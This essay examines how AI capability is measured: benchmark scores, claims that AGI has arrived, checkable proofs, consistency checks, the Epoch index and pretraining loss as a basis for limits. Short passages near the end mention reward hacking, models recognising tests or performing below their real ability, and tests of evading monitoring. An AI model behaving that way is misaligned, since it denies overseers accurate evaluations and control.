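| ARC-AGI-3, reasoning kept | As few actions as the median successful beginner | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Every research-level mathematics problem solved | 97.6% |
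| OSWorld 2.0 | Every task on a computer desktop completed | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | As few actions as the median successful beginner | 62.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Every expert-level question answered | 57.2% |
| Remote Labor Index | Every project as good as a paid professional's | About 21% |

A lower score on one test can be a better result, relative to people, than a higher score on another. No human is an expert in all the subjects on Humanity's Last Exam, so Astra's 57.2% may be more than any individual could score. Its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 means it played about as well as members of the public who solved the games. Its FrontierMath score is far above what almost anyone could achieve, but that test covers only mathematics problems with definite answers.

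Success is also easier to check on some tests than on others. A game level ends when the player wins, and a developer can reward a system in training for solving a mathematical problem correctly. A client who wants an attractive logo cannot supply such a clear check. This difference probably explains much of the gap between Astra's scores on mathematics and on freelance work, though the freelance projects are also longer and many involve images, sound or three-dimensional models.

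A result on one test also cannot be converted into a result on another. A system with a 12-hour horizon on METR's software tasks would not necessarily complete half of the Remote Labor Index, even though the median project there takes a human about that long, because human time measures difficulty only for the kind of task METR used to fit its curve. METR expects horizons to vary enormously between kinds of valuable work.

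Models score lower still on tests closer to an ordinary job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. Tasks from one organisation are a narrow sample, but the comparison with employees is unusually relevant because employers care whether a system can do the job as well as their staff.

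### The announcement that AGI had arrived

The dispute began before Astra. Earlier in 2026, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. Benjamin Todd took the opposite view in *Do we already have AGI?*, written when people online were calling Claude Code and GPT-5.3 AGI. He called the systems superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost all humans at others, and argued that they met none of the four most prominent definitions he could find.

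Todd's list of weaknesses included projects that take more than a couple of days, navigating websites, dealing with people who are trying to cheat, and learning from experience over weeks. He also wrote that leading models could not finish Pokémon, which children complete. By July, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. The other weaknesses he listed have held up better, since METR's and Epoch's results suggest that AI still finds judgement and everyday professional work difficult.

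Some people replied to arguments like Todd's that the raw intelligence already existed and only needed better software around it. Todd answered that some of the gaps are in the models' own skills, and that AGI doesn't exist until someone has built the right software. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 support part of each position. Keeping the model's reasoning raised its score from good to nearly perfect, so the software can matter a great deal. But the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with similar help, reached only 38.3% on easier games, so most of Astra's advantage came from the model itself.

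After Astra's release in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the start of "the AGI era". He said that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said without qualification that "AGI has arrived". In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". His claim was limited to that benchmark, and his foundation declined to call Astra AGI.

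The AGI Society observed that neither executive had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. On 10 September it published a comparison of Astra against tests that researchers have proposed. These include Turing's imitation game, the coffee test and a psychologist's battery of mental tests. Others require a machine to enrol as a student, hold down a job, or create something its designers could not explain. For several tests, the only available evidence came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tried Astra on some of the others. The society concluded that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

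The society also pointed out a confusion about which system deserves credit. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then converted it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is evidence of the systems' combined abilities, but a claim that Astra is an AGI has to rest on what Astra can do itself.

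Gary Marcus replied to Huang by pointing to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had proposed for a bet about AI in 2027. They agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The list keeps four of Marcus's five earlier tasks, leaving out cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, and adds writing accurate short biographies, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and learning a new video game within hours. The other three tasks are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

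This standard is more specific than Huang's, but also very high. Only seven of the tasks are below prize-winning level, so a system needs at least one prize-winning achievement to reach eight. Almost no human could pass, so failing would not show that a system was below human level, though passing would be impressive evidence of breadth. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are encouraging for the video game task but provide little evidence about most of the others.

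### Which parts of the dispute are about facts

People who agreed on every result could still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. More testing can settle some of these disagreements, but others depend on what people want "AGI" to mean.

| Question | Fact or definition? | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Can Astra learn simple new games as efficiently as people? | Fact | Yes, if it keeps its reasoning |
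| Can Astra match professionals on most freelance projects? | Fact | No, on about 21% |
| Can AI do work that takes people several weeks? | Fact | Unclear, because most tests are too short |
| Does the harness count as part of the system? | Definition | ARC Prize reports both results |
| Are the humans ordinary adults or skilled workers? | Definition | Morris and colleagues say skilled, Genewein and colleagues the median human |
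| Do physical tasks count? | Definition | Most recent definitions leave them out |

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, so Astra's 21% on the Remote Labor Index is strong evidence that it did not meet that definition in September. The index covers only freelance projects that can be done remotely, but it would be odd if Astra failed at most of these and outperformed people at most other work. Claude Fable 5.2 came closer, with 41.3%. Even a score above 50% would not be enough by itself to meet the definition, because the index also accepts work that only matches the professional's.

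The case for AGI is stronger if the comparison is with the median adult. Most adults could not complete the freelance projects either, and the average tester scored lower than Astra on ARC-AGI-3 even when Astra had to rely on its notes. But this definition also covers most cognitive tasks, and nobody has published a comparison of Astra with a representative group of adults across that range.

This makes Brockman's and Huang's statements hard to check. ARC Prize's tests support them if they meant that Astra could learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person. But if they meant that a client could give it most freelance jobs and expect professional work, they were wrong, because its work fell short of that standard about four times out of five.

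## Measuring ability beyond the human range

The Remote Labor Index works only as long as its human evaluators can tell whether an agent's work or a professional's is better. If an agent designed a bridge using a principle that no engineer knew, the evaluators might mark it down for looking wrong, as some of AlphaGo's best moves did to spectators. Even if they recognised it as the best bridge anyone had designed, they would have no human design of the same quality to compare it with, so they could say that the agent had surpassed the professionals but not by how much.

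OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Greg Brockman and chief executive Sam Altman, proposed on 30 November 2026 to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits require a measure that still works above the human level. Chess engines can be ranked above that level by playing each other, but trade policies can't be compared that way. The Legg–Hutter score also has no human ceiling, but nobody can calculate it.

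### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check, so people can use them to test a system however far its abilities exceed their own. For example, nobody can quickly factor a well-chosen thousand-digit number, but anyone with a computer can multiply two proposed factors and see whether they give that number.

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes an example from November 2026 about multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps for two matrices with n rows and n columns, so doubling n multiplies the work by about eight. Over decades, researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the lowest possible value to be 2. Maier reports that OpenAI's AI proved it to be exactly 9/4. Even with the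 best possible method, doubling the size of very large matrices would then multiply the work by about 4.8, compared with about 4 if the exponent were 2.

An examiner who graded the answer by expert opinion would have marked it wrong. The proof was grounds for rejecting that opinion because people can check a proof they were unable to find themselves. According to Maier, outside researchers have since re-proved the faster method, which OpenAI published in October, and OpenAI formalized the exponent in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

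Expert review is useful even after a computer has checked every step of a proof, because a proof checker will accept a perfect proof of a slightly different theorem from the one intended. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that in October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This settled half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but said that the earlier human work it rests on had not received proper credit, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. Credit matters for measurement as well as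 fairness, because the more of a proof came from people, the less it shows about the AI alone.

A checked solution to a famous open problem is strong evidence that a system has done something no human had managed, but much weaker evidence of how far above people the system is. Open problems have no difficulty ratings, and some stay open mainly because few people have tried them. Companies may also announce successes and keep quiet about failures. If one lab solved three problems out of three and another solved three out of a thousand, outsiders who heard only about the solutions could not tell the labs apart. Choosing the problems in advance and publishing every result would make the test fairer.

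Other kinds of work allow weaker checks:

| Work | How to check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Verify each step by computer | Whether the theorem is the intended one |
| Computer program | Run it on test cases | What it does in other cases |
| New material | Make it and measure its strength | How it will behave after decades of use |
| Forecast of next month's inflation | Wait a month | Whether the forecaster was lucky |
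| Ten-year economic policy | Wait ten years | What another policy would have achieved |

Policies, business strategies and other long-term plans are the hardest to check. The results take years to arrive, nobody can replay those years with a different plan, and people may disagree about what the plan was supposed to achieve. Luck also makes differences in skill hard to see. If an excellent strategist's plans succeed 60% of the time and an average one's 50%, an observer would need the results of about 150 separate plans to tell them apart fairly reliably. Few leaders carry out that many major plans in a lifetime, and there might be no quick way to show that a system was a better strategist than any human.

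### Contradictions as evidence of error

Even when nobody can check whether a system's answers are correct, it may be possible to check whether they agree with each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) did this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, using sets of questions whose answers must be related in a known way. A superhuman chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast sports records that sometimes worsened over time, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers had added a serious crime to the defendant's criminal record.

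The researchers could find contradictions without knowing who was winning the chess game or who deserved bail. A contradiction can also show the minimum size of an error. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a treaty will pass and a 45% chance that it will not, the two add up to 115%. The correct probabilities add up to 100%, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong by 7.5 percentage points or more, though the contradiction does not show which one.

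A later paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), measures a forecaster's contradictions by how much money someone could make by betting against it. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first party wins, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on the second. It would then have spent $1.20 on tickets that can pay at most a dollar between them, so it would lose at least 20 cents. The researchers found that forecasters with fewer such contradictions also tended to be more accurate, so consistency is a useful indication of accuracy before the outcomes are known.

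But consistent answers can all be wrong. A chess engine that rated every position as equal would pass every test that compares a position with its mirror image. A forecaster who derived every prediction from the same mistaken theory of the economy could be perfectly consistent. If developers trained a system specifically to pass such checks, it might learn to repeat its errors more consistently, and consistency could become weaker evidence of accuracy.

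Contradictions don't show that a system is below human level either. The chess engine in the 2023 study was far stronger than any person, and people contradict themselves too. Consistency checks are therefore better for finding errors in a system that people might otherwise trust than for measuring its ability.

### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Researchers can get around saturation by linking easy and hard benchmarks, so that the scale continues after the easy ones stop being informative. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it is based on work by Ho and colleagues and uses item response theory, which estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty at the same time.

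In its usual form, the model is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is an AI model's capability, D is the difficulty of a benchmark, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The formula has the same form as the one for Elo ratings, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the models' actual scores.

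Suppose that a is 1 for two benchmarks, and an older model scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. The formula places the model 2 units above the easy benchmark and 2 units below the hard one, so the benchmarks are 4 units apart. A newer model scores 88% on the hard benchmark, which places it 2 units above that benchmark and 4 units above the older model. The index can therefore compare models that have taken different tests. The newer model doesn't need to take the easy benchmark, on which the formula predicts it would score 99.8%.

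The units have no natural meaning. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving a, would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point is one-twentieth of the gap between those two models. A model at 180 is not 20% more capable than one at 150, just as a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C.

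Equal gaps on the index also don't mean equal gains in usefulness. In the example's units, a one-unit gain raises a model's benchmark score from 50% to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. Whether those two steps are equally important depends on the work. A system that solves 1% of the great open problems in medicine might matter more than one that improves from 50% to 88% on a school biology exam.

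Claims about the speed of progress are hard to interpret because benchmarks measure only some abilities. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the acceleration beginning in April 2024. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. The agreement between the two measures is some evidence that progress sped up, but both rely heavily on reasoning and on problems with checkable answers, which developers were focusing on at about that time. The abilities that benchmarks leave out may not have accelerated as much.

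Individual scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4. This uncertainty probably grows as models approach the top of the hardest benchmarks. In the example's units, a model that scores 99.5% is 0.7 units above one that scores 99%, the same distance as between 50% and 67%. But on a 200-question test, the gap between 99% and 99.5% is one question, and a single mistake in the answer key could produce it.

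Developers can extend the scale with harder benchmarks, as long as someone knows the right answers or can check them. The index can therefore rank models well above the human level in mathematics, where answers can be checked, but not in political strategy. People could also take the benchmarks and receive a score. But a single number describes a person and a model equally well only if the same benchmarks are hard for both, and models' jagged profiles suggest that this is often not the case.

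### Intelligence as the ability to predict text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. This stage, called pretraining, produces a "base model". Later training, much of it reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI's intelligence comes mainly from pretraining, and that developers should compare models by how well they predict text they have never seen.

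The measure, pretraining loss, is simple to calculate. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. The researcher looks up the probability of "chocolate", takes its natural logarithm and drops the minus sign. The loss is the average of these numbers over all the tokens:

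loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

For example, a model might give the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30. Their average, the loss, is about 1.07, which gives a perplexity of about 2.9. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.9 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so it is also called "log-perplexity".

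Predicting text can require many other skills. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =", a model has to retrieve or calculate the answer, and understanding a proof helps in predicting its next line. Pachocki points out that predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because a good predictor needs to store only what it could not predict.

OpenAI has favoured this measure for some time. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, describes how OpenAI relied on loss when it trained GPT-4.5, because public benchmark questions, or close variants, often turn up in the training data. OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. The next table converts some of the resulting figures into the average probability (geometric mean) of the correct token, shown in the last column. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*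 (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the value for GPT-3.5, and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, gives the figures for the other models.

| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
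| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

The models' abilities changed enormously with these seemingly small improvements. Stanciuc reports that as the loss fell, fluent conversation came first, then expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between losses of about 0.70 and 0.68, where perplexity is close to 2 (quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He adds that he does not know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them.

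OpenAI may be close to that range. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the faster rate continued from the unreleased November model, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the older rate, it would take about one and a half years to reach 0.70 and two and a half to reach 0.68.

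Loss is attractive partly because it can measure improvement beyond the best human score and could give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. But it does not show where the human level is. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* that people predicted text worse than even fairly small language models of the time. By this measure, AI passed people years before it could do most of their work. Loss also has a lower limit, because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, and nobody knows exactly where that limit is.

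We also can't tell from a model's loss which abilities it has. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. The pattern Stanciuc describes is visible only in hindsight. A government that knew a model's loss was 0.69 would have reason to expect new abilities, but would not know whether to prepare for better medicines or better cyberattacks.

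### Nearly equal loss, very different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December and published the losses of Anthropic's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it does not account for reinforcement learning.

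The next table lists the losses that 机器之心 reports for the two companies alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The losses are comparable only within a company.

| Model | Company | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
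| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3's capability score is 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

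Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's full list. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost three years apart but have similar losses, so apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later training. Loss and capability scores agree over longer periods, and the models in the table with the lowest losses also have the highest scores. But both measures have improved with time, so their agreement doesn't show how much of the gain in capability came from better prediction.

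Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two. He took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured how well their base models predicted text written after their training ended. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's loss and its release date:

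predicted score = constant + (b × loss) + (g × release date)

Ivanov estimates that g, the yearly rise in scores among models with equal loss, is 6.9 points (range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast (range 35% to 75%). He infers that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also applies to the leading companies' private models.

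The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, but it is based on only 19 models, some from the same developers. Later models also tend to have lower loss, which makes the effects of loss and release date hard to separate. The companies in Ivanov's data were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would probably put more money and staff into later training, and capabilities could then rise faster than he estimates. Ivanov warns that he cannot be sure how far the trend would hold under such a limit.

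### Different rulers, and reasons to bend them

OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, and some text is easier to predict than other text, so Anthropic's loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's 0.761 do not show that Anthropic's model is three times as good at predicting text. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token.

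Suppose that two companies' models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one company divides the sentence into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes the difference. OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that this adjustment is easy, and Ivanov corrected for tokens in his own comparison. Companies would still have to use the same text, and none of them could have trained on it.

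Even OpenAI's own curve may not be fully consistent. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he reports that OpenAI admitted having only a small amount of held-out data. Another objection is that newer models train more on code, so a test on code exaggerates their progress. Ivanov, who tested open-weight models, got similar results with code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, which answers the objection for those models but only indirectly for OpenAI's.

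Companies now try to lower the loss. If a limit stopped them from continuing once the loss was low, they would have a reason to make it look higher, and Kaplan argues that they would lose almost nothing by doing so. According to 机器之心, he suggests that a developer could change how training slows down at the end, use a different training objective, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Each could raise the loss without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, but they would notice if a company made its product worse to lower its score on a broad index.

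In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity as soon as a Z appears in the test, because the logarithm of zero is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable at everything else. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is nevertheless harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives, although a company could easily sabotage its result on a particular text. Kaplan's objection seems stronger when companies enforce the limit on themselves. An outside examiner with access to the model could choose the text and its format, which would rule out some of these tricks.

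Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. 机器之心 gives Anthropic's scores for misaligned behaviour in four recent models, where lower is better. The score falls from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the most capable, Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan treats this as preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. Any measure of a finished model has this weakness, because the model may recognise the test or perform below its real ability.

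### Limits relative to people

Many laws use the amount of computation that went into training instead of loss. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place obligations on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Unlike loss, the amount of computation doesn't reflect improvements in training methods, which let companies train more capable models with less computation. 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, fall below the 10²⁶ threshold.

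Pachocki would use loss together with other measurements to set common limits. Developers would promise not to pass a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI's behaviour. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but add broad capability scores measured after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants independent evaluators inside the companies, with access to unreleased models. 机器之心 puts Anthropic's best internal model in November at 186.3 on its capability index, almost seven points above Fable 5.2, so tests of public products alone would miss the most capable systems.

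Kaplan and Pachocki both want several measurements, and neither thinks that loss captures everything. They differ mainly over how much weight loss should have once companies have a reason to manipulate it. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 is a strong argument against relying on loss alone, but a weaker one against Pachocki's proposal, which also mentions other measurements without saying what they are.

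Another difficulty with Altman and Brockman's proposal is that they want to limit AI's ability *relative to people*, while perplexity compares one model's predictions with another's. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ", but an IQ score compares a person with other people. Companies could agree to stop at a loss of 0.70 without knowing whether a model at that level would be worse than human experts at planning a war, slightly better, or far better.

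The proposal would also let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. If people become more capable mainly by using AI, someone would have to decide whether to compare systems with people who have those tools or people who don't. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one did not. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but no existing measure can quantify that distance.
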